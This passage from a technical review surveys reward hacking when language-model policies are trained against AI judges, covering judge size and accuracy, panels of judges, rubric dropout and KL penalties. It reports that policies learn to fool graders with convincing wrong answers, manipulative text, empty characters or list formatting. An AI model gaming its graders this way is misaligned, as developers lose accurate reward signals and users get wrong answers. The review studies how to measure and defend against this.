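The same pattern appeared when judges compared two answers instead of grading one. An 8B reasoning judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b's choice 94.8% of the time, compared with 90.0% for a non-reasoning judge. Again, only the policy trained with the reasoning judge earned high ratings from gpt-oss-120b, and it relied on manipulating the grader to get them. Training took about six times as long because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers in a group.

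### Twelve pairs of policy and judge

Wang's October 2026 preprint compares 12 pairs of policy and judge on GSM8K. Because GSM8K has known answers, Wang could measure how far a policy exploits its judge's errors without relying on another judge. Wang, the only author, designed the study. Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model, performed all the computations and wrote the manuscript, and Wang reports checking all the figures and numbers.

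The table gives the results for the 0.5B policy, which started with an accuracy of 0.33. The third column gives the typical step at which the fooled fraction first reached 0.3. The fooled fraction is the rise in the false-positive rate divided by the largest possible rise.

| Judge | AUC before training | Step at which fooled fraction reached 0.3 | Fooled fraction, steps 101–150 | Accuracy at step 150 |
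|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.740 | 14 | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.844 | 17 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.885 | 49 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.2, 3B | 0.762 | 19 | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 0.842 | 23 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 0.759 | 13 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 0.829 | 17 | 0.85 | 0.21 |

Within each family, the larger judge had a lower fooled fraction late in training. Across families, size predicted the fooled fraction poorly. At 7 or 8 billion parameters, it was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo, so a 7B OLMo judge did no better than a 3B judge from either of the other families. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiments, a policy also exploited a 7B process reward model faster than a 1.5B one from a different developer.

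A judge's accuracy predicted its late fooled fraction better than its size did. Over all 12 pairs, the rank correlation between AUC and late fooled fraction was −0.69, where −1 would mean that a more accurate judge always had a lower fooled fraction. The 95% interval runs from −0.94 to −0.14, but it is too narrow because the pairs share policies and judges. Qwen 3B and Llama 8B had late fooled fractions of 0.82 and 0.67, despite almost identical AUCs.

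The cause of the differences between families is unclear. The best judge and both policies were Qwen models, and nobody has repeated the experiment with Llama or OLMo policies. In the Llama and OLMo families, the larger and smaller judges came from different releases, so the effect of size is hard to isolate.

Arithmetic slips made up a similar share of the errors missed by weaker and stronger judges, so stronger judges did not simply get better at catching them. Among 40 accepted wrong solutions for each Qwen judge, the first error was an arithmetic slip in 10 for the 1.5B judge, 12 for the 3B judge and 9 for the 7B judge. Wrong solutions that fooled the 3B and 7B judges also fooled a 3B Llama judge to some extent, whereas those that fooled the 1.5B judge hardly did. The errors that remain with a stronger judge may therefore be ones that other judges also miss, although some of the solutions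 counted as fooling the 7B judge were correct.

Wang also checked whether the fooled fraction rose only because the policy's remaining errors were on harder problems. On 324 problems that both policies had failed in every sample before training, the late fooled fraction for the 7B Qwen judge was 0.37 for the smaller policy and 0.34 for the larger one. These figures are close to those for all problems, so the shift toward harder problems is probably not the main explanation.

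### What the strongest judge achieved

Training with the 7B Qwen judge avoided most of the harm that weaker judges caused, but it did not detectably improve the policies. The 0.5B policy started and finished at 0.33 accuracy, and the 1.5B policy started and finished at 0.61. In the control runs that rewarded correct answers, only the 1.5B policy improved detectably, so the lack of improvement can be attributed to the judge only for that policy. Each control had only two runs of 150 steps, and longer runs might have improved the 0.5B policy.

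Accuracy during training looked much better because of the early rise on random samples described earlier, which Wang calls sampling sharpening. After 50 steps with the 3B Qwen judge, the 1.5B policy's accuracy on held-out problems had risen by 0.23 when it sampled answers at random, but by only 0.035 when it always chose the most probable token, and the interval for the smaller gain included zero.

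The control runs had the same early rise, so the rise is not evidence of either hacking or a good judge. One planned validity check failed because remeasuring the starting policies gave accuracies of 0.31 and 0.58 instead of 0.33 and 0.61. Wang did not find the cause, but both sets of values lead to the same conclusion.

Wang then tested whether measurements made before training could predict how badly a judge would be fooled. From eight candidates, Wang selected a measure of how quickly the chance of a correct answer rises with the judge's raw score. On the first eight pairs, its rank correlation with the late fooled fraction was 0.95, compared with 0.76 for AUC. But on three new judges, AUC ranked all three correctly, while the selected measure put two in the wrong order. This shows how easily a measure chosen after the results are known can look better than it is. The test doesn't establish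 that AUC is a good predictor, because a random guess would rank three judges correctly one time in six.

### The judge's lead over the policy

A judge might resist hacking because it is accurate or because it is more capable than the policy. If resistance depends on the judge's lead over the policy, a more capable policy should hack the same judge sooner, but changing the policy should make little difference if resistance depends only on the judge's accuracy. The distinction matters to developers because a judge that is adequate today may have to supervise more capable policies later.

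Wang measures the lead as

lead = logit(AUC) − logit(policy accuracy)

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). For the 0.5B policy and the 3B Qwen judge, the lead is logit(0.844) − logit(0.33), or 1.69 + 0.71 = 2.40. For the 1.5B policy and the 7B judge, it is 1.93 − 0.45, or about 1.49 before rounding the inputs. If the lead sets the pace, the first pair should resist hacking for at least as long as the second. Instead, the fooled fraction reached 0.3 after about 17 steps in the first pair and 45 in the second.

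A second comparison gave the same result. The 0.5B policy with the 1.5B judge had a lead of 1.76 and took 14 steps, while the 1.5B policy with the 3B judge had a lead of 0.99 and took about 23. Wang chose both comparisons before running the 3B judge but added the 0.3 threshold later. The differences run in the same direction at the original threshold of 0.5.

These comparisons change both the policy and the judge. Wang's results also allow a simpler test that holds the judge fixed. The table shows the step at which the fooled fraction reached 0.3.

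| Judge | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 14 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 17 | 23 |
| Llama-3.2, 3B | 19 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 49 | 45 |

If a policy's lead in accuracy determined how quickly it fooled a judge, the more accurate 1.5B policy should have fooled each judge sooner. It did so with only one of the four judges, and that difference was well within the margin of error. With the 3B Qwen judge, the 1.5B policy took longer, and the interval for that difference excluded zero.

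One result does favor the lead. At the higher threshold of 0.5, the larger policy fooled the 7B judge sooner, at about 90 steps compared with 192. But the fooled fraction for this judge settled slightly below 0.5, so small fluctuations could decide when a run crossed the threshold. The two policies also settled at the same level once Wang corrected for right answers that the grading program had misread.

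The statistics cannot formally separate the two explanations. The measure of lead contains the AUC, and with only two policies it differs from the AUC only by the constant that Wang subtracts for each policy. The late fooled fraction had a correlation of −0.30 with the lead and −0.69 with the AUC, but the interval for the difference between these correlations reached zero. Neither measure's correlation with the speed of hacking could be distinguished from zero.

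Other experiments also suggest that the judge's absolute size matters more than its size relative to the policy. Gao and colleagues trained two policies against a 12-million-parameter reward model, one 100 times its size and the other 500 times, and both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. According to Wang's summary, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2025) varied the sizes of both the policy and the judge in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the policies on creative writing with a form of DPO that collects new comparisons during training. The judge's size mattered most, even when the judge was already far larger than the policy. The paper adds only modest support because ICLR rejected it and creative writing has no correct answers.

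The most important test of whether a judge's lead over the policy matters would use a judge clearly weaker than the policy, but nobody has tested this well on problems with known answers. Wang tried one judge smaller than the policy, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, but it was about as capable, solving 58.5% of the held-out problems compared with the policy's 61%. The policy fooled this judge about as quickly as it fooled the 1.5B Qwen2.5 judge. Wang also cites a 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues in which weakening the judge made hacking faster, but this lowers both the judge's accuracy and its lead, so either could explain the result.

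All of Wang's policies had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and each pair had only two to four runs. The judges gave a one-word verdict without reasoning. A much more capable policy might find judge errors that these policies could not trigger. If so, the lead would start to matter at a size the experiments did not reach.

### Accurate judges that train worse policies

Two experiments show that training a judge to be more accurate can make it easier to hack, so accuracy alone may not explain why some judges resist hacking.

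*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studied judges that see the reference answer and only decide whether the policy's answer matches it. A rule-based program checked each answer first. Such programs almost never accept a wrong answer, but they can reject a correct one in an unexpected format, such as 0.5π instead of 90°. A 1.5-billion-parameter model therefore reviewed the answers the program rejected.

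Huang and colleagues used this combination to train a 7B policy on mathematics. With a general-purpose reasoning model as the reviewer, the policy averaged 57.3% on six benchmarks, compared with 55.0% when trained with the program alone. They then fine-tuned the reviewer for accuracy. On the answers it would review, the share of its acceptances that were right rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and the share of correct answers it accepted rose from 0.49 to 0.62. But the best policy trained with the fine-tuned reviewer averaged only 55.6%.

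To look for hacking, the study compared the training reward with verdicts from GPT-4o, which had agreed closely with human graders in an earlier check. Fine-tuned judges were more prone to accept certain meaningless patterns in an answer. Access to the reference answer did not prevent this, even though it made their task much simpler than judging a solution without one.

Their results on deliberation also appear to conflict with Liu and colleagues' experiment. Reviewers that wrote out their reasoning were easy to fool with empty characters or garbled text, whether or not they had been fine-tuned. Reviewers trained to give a verdict directly were much more robust, and a policy trained with one of them showed no hacking. The task may explain the difference. Comparing two short answers requires little deliberation, so writing out reasoning may add more chances for error than useful checks. Nobody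 has tested this explanation by giving the same judges both tasks.

Lai, Huang and colleagues, in *R-Align*, compared two reasoning judges with nearly identical benchmark scores. Qwen3-14B chose the better of two answers 74.1%, 87.9% and 65.2% of the time on three benchmarks, while RRM-32B, a larger model trained specifically to judge, scored 74.7%, 88.5% and 65.1%. The researchers used each judge to train an 8B policy on general requests. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with the 32B judge collapsed on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following, while the one trained with the 14B judge improved.

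The difference appeared in the judges' explanations. A judge can choose the better answer for a bad reason, such as its bullet points when the answer is actually better because it shows empathy. Gemini 3 Pro compared each explanation with a reference explanation and flagged those that missed the main reason. Among correct choices on the first benchmark, it flagged 59.0% of the 32B judge's explanations and 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's. A policy trained with a judge that relies on bullet points can earn reward by adding them, so a bad reason that does no harm on the benchmark can cause reward hacking during training.

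Training a judge only on whether its choices were right could make its explanations worse. After this training, Qwen3-14B's accuracy on the first benchmark rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct choices with a flagged explanation rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. When Lai and colleagues rewarded a correct choice only if its explanation was also sound, accuracy reached 76.3% and the flagged share fell to 29.2%.

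They report that ordinary accuracy predicted policy performance weakly, with correlations of 0.22 to 0.38 on the three benchmarks, while a measure requiring both a correct choice and a sound explanation had correlations of 0.92 to 0.96. But this contrast depends heavily on the collapsed run. Without that run, the correlations on the first benchmark are about 0.81 for ordinary accuracy and 0.90 for the stricter measure, based on the six policies whose scores the paper lists. The stricter measure also depends on Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference explanations and decided whether the judges' explanations matched them.

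Better explanations led to better policies overall. The policy trained with the improved 14B judge averaged 61.7 over eight benchmarks, compared with 59.4 for the judge trained only on choices and 53.9 before any policy training. Most of the improvement came from general conversation and writing tests, several of which also rely on AI judges. On the 2025 AIME, which has checkable answers, all six policies scored below the starting policy's 67.6%. The policy trained with the improved 14B judge lost only 0.4 points, while one trained with an 8B judge that had learned only from choices fell to 58.3%. The competition has only 30 problems, so small differences mean little, but the 9.3-point loss is equivalent to about three problems.

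## Judge ensembles and varied criteria

A policy trained against one judge can learn to exploit that judge's errors. A developer can instead score each solution with several judges, called an ensemble or a panel, so that a wrong solution earns a high reward only if more than one judge overrates it. This works only to the extent that the judges make errors on different solutions. Wang's results give some reason to doubt that they do, since a Llama judge also overrated, to some extent, the wrong solutions that the larger Qwen judges overrated.

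### Three ways to combine scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning the scores R_1 to R_k of k judges into one reward:

mean: M = (R_1 + … + R_k)/k

minimum: the lowest of R_1, …, R_k

mean minus a variance penalty: M − λ·[(R_1 − M)² + … + (R_k − M)²]/k

The constant λ sets how much disagreement lowers the reward. Suppose three judges score three answers out of 10, and λ is 0.5.

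| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 7, 6, 7 | 6.7 | 6 | 6.6 |
| Wrong, fools one judge | 10, 6, 5 | 7.0 | 5 | 4.7 |
| Wrong, fools all three | 9, 9, 9 | 9.0 | 9 | 9.0 |

The mean cuts one judge's error to a third, but the wrong answer still scores higher than the sound one here. The minimum and the variance penalty both put the sound answer ahead. No rule helps with the answer that all three judges overrate, because its scores are the same as those of an excellent answer.

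If the judges only accept or reject, taking the minimum means requiring every judge to accept. If each of three judges independently accepts 90% of correct solutions, the panel accepts only 73% of them.

### A worked example of shared error

Suppose each of three judges accepts 40% of wrong answers. If their errors are independent, all three accept the same wrong answer 6.4% of the time (0.4³), so requiring a unanimous vote looks like a large improvement.

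If half of the wrong answers look plausible, and each judge accepts 70% of those and 10% of the rest, each judge still accepts 40% of wrong answers overall. But all three accept the same wrong answer 17% of the time (0.5 × 0.7³ + 0.5 × 0.1³). A developer who measured only the individual judges would expect 6.4% and get nearly three times as many false acceptances.

Training then makes the problem worse, even though the judges don't change. Plausible wrong answers earn more reward, so the policy writes more of them. Once they make up 90% of its wrong answers, each judge accepts 64% of wrong answers overall and the unanimous panel accepts 31%. A majority vote accepts 41% before training and 71% afterwards, which is more than any single judge accepts.

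### How many independent judges a panel is worth

For judges that give scores, Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from a standard formula. If each of J judges has an error with variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, then

variance of the mean score's error = σ²·[1/J + ρ·(J − 1)/J]

Averaging J equally noisy judges whose errors have pairwise correlation ρ gives the same variance as averaging J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges. In a test with reward models from three families, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a ρ of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 1.8 independent ones.

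The 1.5 figure may be too pessimistic. Afrin and Shihab measured the judges' errors against another AI judge, and they prove that random noise in such a reference cannot be distinguished from an error that all the judges share. The true correlation could therefore be lower.

Disagreement among judges is an unreliable sign of scoring errors because judges can share the same errors. For J judges whose errors have variance σ² and pairwise correlation ρ, the expected variance of their scores around their mean is σ²·(1 − ρ)·(J − 1)/J, which shrinks as ρ rises. If every judge overrates an answer by two points, the scores are identical to those of an answer that is two points better, and only an outside measure of quality can distinguish the two.

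### Ensembles of trained reward models

Coste and colleagues' experiment followed the design of Gao and colleagues. A 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold standard and labeled the training comparisons. The researchers trained five proxy reward models from the same pretrained model on the same data, varying only the random seed. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. They then optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter policy by best-of-n, with n up to 12,500, or by PPO, a reinforcement learning method that predates GRPO.

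With 44-million-parameter proxies and best-of-n, the ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The gold score did not decline at any n when the ensemble used the minimum or the variance penalty, but it did decline with the mean when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization, but eliminated it only when the researchers added a small KL penalty.

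These results are surprisingly good for models that differ only in their seed, probably because the gold model supplied the labels. Apart from the random flips, the labels were correct by the study's own standard, which means many of the proxies' errors came from how each one happened to fit the data. A new seed changes those errors but not a bias learned from the labels, such as a preference for longer answers.

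Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data and judges that differed in pretraining as well as fine-tuning. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, then fine-tuned each one five times. This let them compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members shared the same pretraining. They also had to add a term to the training loss, because preference comparisons determine only the differences between scores on the same prompt. Without that term, one model's scores on a prompt could all be five points lower than another's, and the ensemble's minimum score would always come from that model.

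All 25 reward models for a given task and size were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. Yet two models with different pretraining chose different answers from the same 16 candidates more than half the time, both for summaries and for a helpful assistant's replies. Lai and colleagues' comparison of two judges also found large differences in what the judges would reward, despite equal accuracy on a benchmark.

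Separate pretraining made a better ensemble. When the 3-billion-parameter models chose among summaries of Reddit posts, a larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to the starting policy's in the following share of cases:

| Judge | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single reward model | 85.3% |
| Mean of five, shared pretraining | 87.3% |
| Mean of five, separate pretraining | 90% |

Reinforcement learning gave the same ordering. The gold score fell most often with single reward models and least often with separately pretrained ensembles. The rule for combining scores mattered little, though the mean was usually best or nearly best and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. This differs from what Coste and colleagues found with noisy labels.

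Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for habits that no ensemble prevented. About 8% of the assistant replies in the human data were lists. After training, roughly half of the policy's replies were lists under three of the five reward models and under the ensemble of all five. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was general quality, and dropped numbers when the reward was factual consistency. They suggest this happens because reward models disagree about borderline answers but extrapolate in the same direction once training has moved the policy far from the data, where a developer needs them to disagree.

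Neither study measured reasoning. Afrin and Shihab come closer with a test on GSM8K, in which five judges chose among 32 solutions from a 360-million-parameter model. On 120 test problems, choosing by the mean score gave a correct solution 10.0% of the time, 2.8 percentage points more than the average single judge (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Choosing by the minimum score or with the variance penalty gave 10.8%, which is one more problem correct. Only about 3% of the model's solutions were correct, so the result is modest support for using several judges. It does not establish that judges from different families work better than judges from one, because Afrin and Shihab compared panels by size and by the rule for combining scores, not by family.

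### Unanimous panels against a trained policy

Zhou tested a more varied panel of judges on the GSM8K policy whose pass rate rose while its accuracy stayed near 20%. The panel included Qwen3-4B, which had supplied the training reward, and two judges from other model families, and it accepted an answer only if all three did. The table shows the share of wrong answers accepted in the run Zhou reports in full.

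| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| All three | 44% | 55% |

The panel's figure after training averaged 65% over three runs. In the run shown, the panel was barely stricter than Llama alone, so the other two judges added almost nothing.

If the three judges' errors were independent, all three would have accepted 24% of the wrong answers before training and 47% after it (the product of their individual rates). Correlation between their errors added 20 percentage points to the panel's false acceptances before training but only 8 afterwards. By the end, most of the false acceptances came from the high rates of the individual judges. The training reward did not involve Llama or Gemma, so the rise in their rates is the clearest sign that judges in general tend to accept the policy's new errors.

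Judges' errors also overlap without any training. When Qwen3-1.7B wrote programs for recent coding problems, a panel of two Qwen judges and one Gemma judge unanimously accepted 16% of the incorrect programs, 2.4 times the rate expected if their errors were independent.

Training on the panel's verdict from the start did not prevent this in Zhou's three runs, measured on 128 problems. The panel's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%, and accuracy did not change. Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, accepted 56% of the wrong answers before training and 85% after. Its rate rose to 77% when Qwen3-4B alone supplied the reward, so training on the panel's verdict seems to have produced wrong answers that were at least as convincing. The comparison is rough because the 77% comes from the full test set. The 14B judge also belongs to the same family as one panel member, so a held-out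 judge from a fourth family would have been a better test.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on GSM8K with an ensemble of evaluators and found that the reward was smoother than with a single evaluator. Accuracy improved at first but still fell late in training, while the ensemble's reward continued to rise.

Judges can also share a tendency to reject correct answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", which earned half the reward of an accepted answer. Five judges from different developers voted on each answer, and the threshold was strict enough that only 35% of the untrained model's answers were accepted. The training data contained twelve correct answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, and the majority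 rejected ten or eleven of them. On new questions, the two trained models then refused to name 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known. When rejections were random but led to as many refusals overall, the models refused to name only 19% and 50%, so strictness alone does not explain the loss. No one has tested whether judges also share doubts about whole types of reasoning.

### A theorem about panels and its main assumption

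Zhou also offers a proof that no ordinary way of combining verdicts can solve the problem. Let s measure how plausible a wrong answer looks, and let q_i(s) be the probability that judge i accepts it. The theorem assumes that

1. every q_i(s) stays level or rises as s rises, and
2. once s is known, the judges' verdicts are independent.

Consider any rule that accepts when all the judges accept, and that never switches from accepting to rejecting because one more judge accepts. Unanimity and majority voting both qualify. Let h(s) be the probability that the panel accepts. Then h(s) never falls as s rises, and

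h(s) ≥ q_1(s) × q_2(s) × … × q_N(s)

To prove this, we can give each judge a random number between 0 and 1 and have it accept if the number is at most q_i(s). Raising s can only turn rejections into acceptances, and under such a rule extra acceptances can never change the panel's verdict from accept to reject. So if training can make wrong answers plausible enough that every judge almost always accepts them, the panel will almost always accept them too.

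The mathematics is sound, but the result depends mostly on the assumption of a single signal s. Real judges may respond to different features. If a confident setup fools one judge and neatly laid out arithmetic fools another, a wrong answer needs both features to pass. The policy may rarely produce such answers, in which case training would reinforce them slowly. The theorem doesn't establish how long training would take to make them common, or whether it would do so at all.

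A judge may also not follow the signal. One that redoes the sum, for example, will reject 5 + 8 + 28 = 31 however plausible the rest of the solution looks. A panel that accepts an answer only when all its members do can never accept more wrong answers than its strictest member. Zhou accepts this exception. The theorem therefore rules out rescue only for panels whose members all share a weakness.

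Zhou's measurements are only weak evidence for a single signal shared by all the judges. After training, the judges' verdicts on wrong answers had pairwise correlations between 0.29 and 0.38. Such a signal could produce these values, but so could several signals that each affect only some of the judges. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could train a separate policy against each judge and test whether all the policies learn the same kinds of error.

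### Changing the rewarded criteria at each step

A panel multiplies the cost of judging. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, keep a single judge and vary which parts of its rubric count. At each training step, their method drops a random fraction f of the criteria for each prompt, keeping at least three, and calculates the reward from the rest:

reward = Σ m_k·w_k·s_k / Σ m_k·w_k

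Here w_k is the weight of criterion k, s_k is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 otherwise, and m_k is 1 if the criterion is kept and 0 if it is dropped. All 16 responses to a prompt have the same kept criteria, because GRPO compares the responses with each other, which would be meaningless if their criteria differed. The method needs no additional judge calls.

Dropping criteria hardly changes which responses training favors on average. It mainly makes the reward less reliable for a response that depends on one criterion. Suppose one response leads its group by one point on a single criterion, and another leads by a tenth of a point on each of ten. If the method keeps each criterion with probability one half, both have an average lead of half a point, but the standard deviation of the lead is 0.5 for the first and 0.16 for the second. A template that satisfies only "well organized" therefore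 gets a more variable reward than a response that is better on many criteria. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition and have not established it as the cause of their results.

They trained Qwen3 policies on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. For the gold score, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policies' responses to separate benchmarks, using those benchmarks' own rubrics. The table gives the average gold score, in percent, over steps 400 to 600.

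| Policy and field | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout had little effect on the best score a policy reached during training, but it slowed the decline that followed. In the 8B science runs, the gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped, so most of the overoptimization remained.

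The medical gains may be noise. Yang and colleagues ran the 4B medical policy twice with half the criteria dropped, and it scored 26.2 and 23.1. Their table shows the higher score, but the lower one is no better than training without dropout. The 3.1-point gap between runs with identical settings is as large as any of the medical gains. The 8B science policy's gains of 6.4 and 7.0 points are more convincing, although each comes from a single run.

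The same caution applies to the best dropout rate. Yang and colleagues recommend 30 to 50%, based on 8B medical runs at five rates:

| Criteria dropped | 0% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold score | 28.2 | 28.7 | 29.2 | 28.5 | 30.1 | 27.7 |

Raising the rate should eventually hurt, since the remaining criteria would no longer cover everything a good response needs. But all six scores are within 2.4 points of each other, so these runs don't show precisely which rate is best.

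Varying the criteria also doesn't correct the judge's errors. In the 8B science runs without dropout, GPT-4o-mini accepted but Claude Sonnet rejected 37.3% of all criteria. The share was still 29.5% when training dropped half the criteria. Random selection makes each criterion a less dependable target, but a judge that gives credit for points the response doesn't state can still do so on the remaining criteria.

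Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method further. If three criteria require the same thing and the method drops each with probability one half, all three disappear together only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested Block Dropout, which groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit, so the shared requirement disappears about half the time. Block Dropout scored between 0.8 and 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six combinations of field and policy size. The largest gain, for the 4B medical policy, comes from comparing the later of two runs for each method. In the earlier runs, ordinary dropout scored higher, 26.2 to 25.1.

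## KL penalties and early stopping

Ensembles and rubric dropout change the reward. A KL penalty leaves the judge's errors in place and makes it costly for the policy to move away from its starting point. Training then maximizes

expected judge score − b × KL divergence from the starting policy

where b is a constant that the developer chooses (not the b in Gao and colleagues' curves).

Training code usually estimates the penalty one token at a time, while the judge's score usually comes only once, at the end of the answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the penalty for a token as b times the difference between its log probability under the current policy and under the starting policy. If training has raised a token's probability from 0.3 to 0.9 and b is 0.05, the penalty is 0.05 × ln 3, or about 0.055.

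### What the penalty does to good and bad answers

This objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(score/b), then rescales so the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller b means a weaker penalty.

In a hypothetical case, a policy gives three kinds of answer to a problem. Sound answers start with a probability of 0.30 and get a judge score of 0.8. Convincing wrong answers start at 0.01 and score 1.0, and obviously wrong answers start at 0.69 and score 0.2.

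| b | Sound | Convincing but wrong | Plainly wrong | Mean judge score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.8 |
| 0.15 | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 1.0 |
| 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.65 | under 0.001 | 0.93 | 2.7 |
| 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.999 | under 0.001 | 1.00 | 4.6 |

Before training, the judge's score correlates at 0.96 with soundness, so this judge would pass most tests. With the KL penalty b at 0.2 or 0.15, training replaces plainly wrong answers with sound ones. With weaker penalties, training replaces the sound answers with convincing wrong ones, and the mean judge score rises throughout.

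The solution depends only on an answer's starting probability and its score. If a sound answer and a wrong one match on both, they end up equally probable. The penalty therefore limits how far the policy moves without distinguishing good changes from bad ones.

The KL penalty gives some protection against rare errors, though less than one might expect. Convincing wrong answers become more common than sound ones when the penalty coefficient b falls below 0.2/ln 30, or about 0.059. If the wrong answers had started at one in 10,000 instead of one in 100, the threshold would be about 0.025. Making the error 100 times rarer therefore lets the developer reduce b by only a little more than half.

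### Experiments with the penalty

Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size, using several KL penalty weights. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. It only made the gold score level off earlier, much like stopping the run early. Because the penalty widened the gap between the two scores, Gao and colleagues left it out of their other experiments. They warn that the result could be sensitive to the training settings.

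One reason for the weak result may be that KL divergence includes changes unrelated to quality. A policy that begins every solution with a new but harmless phrase diverges from the initial policy without getting better or worse. Gao and colleagues also point out that a small, well-targeted change could alter behavior substantially while barely increasing KL divergence.

Liu and colleagues ran a similar test with a language-model judge. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on general instructions against their 14B non-reasoning judge, with KL penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. All five runs showed similar reward hacking when gpt-oss-120b graded the answers. A large enough weight would have to prevent hacking, since the policy could hardly change, but none of the weights tested was large enough for this pair of models.

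The weights in GRPO are also hard to compare with b in the example, because GRPO divides the score differences within a group by their standard deviation before applying the penalty. A weight of w thus acts roughly like a b of w times that standard deviation. With a weight of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the effective b is 0.03. If the policy's answers later become so alike that the standard deviation falls to 0.01, the effective b falls to 0.001. A fixed weight can therefore become a much weaker penalty late in training, when overoptimization usually appears.

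### Reasoning tasks

Many developers now train reasoning models without a KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* names GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples, and explains that the penalty slows training and may not improve the result. Those recipes use rule-based rewards. A program that matches final answers stays about as accurate when the policy changes, so there is less reason to keep the policy near its starting point. This reason for dropping the penalty no longer applies when a developer copies such a recipe but replaces the program with a judge.

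In the same paper's GSM8K test, a 0.5B policy hacked a judge that saw the true answer. The paper's own method prevented this hacking and reportedly outperformed a KL penalty across the paper's experiments. But the GSM8K test is weak evidence about larger models because the policy was very small and the problems were easy.

The paper's method, gradient regularization, penalizes the steepness of the reward instead of the policy's distance from its starting point. The gradient norm measures how sharply the average judge score changes when the policy's parameters change slightly. Training subtracts a multiple of the squared norm from the objective. The argument is that nearly identical answers should have nearly the same true quality, so if their scores differ greatly, at least one score must be wrong. A policy that avoids steep regions should avoid some of the judge's errors.

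This can help only with sharp errors, where the reward changes steeply around the error. The reward is steep if a judge accepts one odd arrangement of symbols but rejects slight variations of it. It may be flat if the judge accepts almost any wrong solution with a confident setup. The paper acknowledges that it has not shown whether the method avoids flat but incorrect regions, and its theory assumes continuous outputs, whereas text is discrete.

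The paper also studies reference resets, which periodically make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty. On summarization, resets led to flatter regions and better results. The exact solution does not predict this. In the invented case, four rounds at b = 0.2, each trained to its optimum, produce the same policy as one round at b = 0.05, and only 35% of that policy's answers are sound. Any benefit must therefore come from the path training takes before it reaches the optimum.

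### Rare answers with extreme scores

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) identifies a case where a KL penalty gives no protection. The paper models the proxy score as true quality plus an error, and the penalty can fail when that error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential function.

Suppose a score exceeds t with probability 1/t², which is a heavy tail. Scores above 1,000 then average 2,000, so a policy that produces them once in every 1,000 answers, instead of once in a million, raises its average score by about 2. Its KL divergence from the original policy is about 0.006 nats. Producing scores above a million once in every million answers also adds about 2 to the average, but the divergence is only 0.000013 nats. With ever rarer and higher scores, the policy can raise its average reward by any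 amount while the divergence stays close to zero. Nearly all its answers stay the same, so true quality hardly changes.

With a light tail, this strategy no longer keeps the KL divergence small. If the probability of a score above t is e^(−t), either version requires a divergence of about 1 nat. Kwa and colleagues prove that if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the best policy's true quality without limit.

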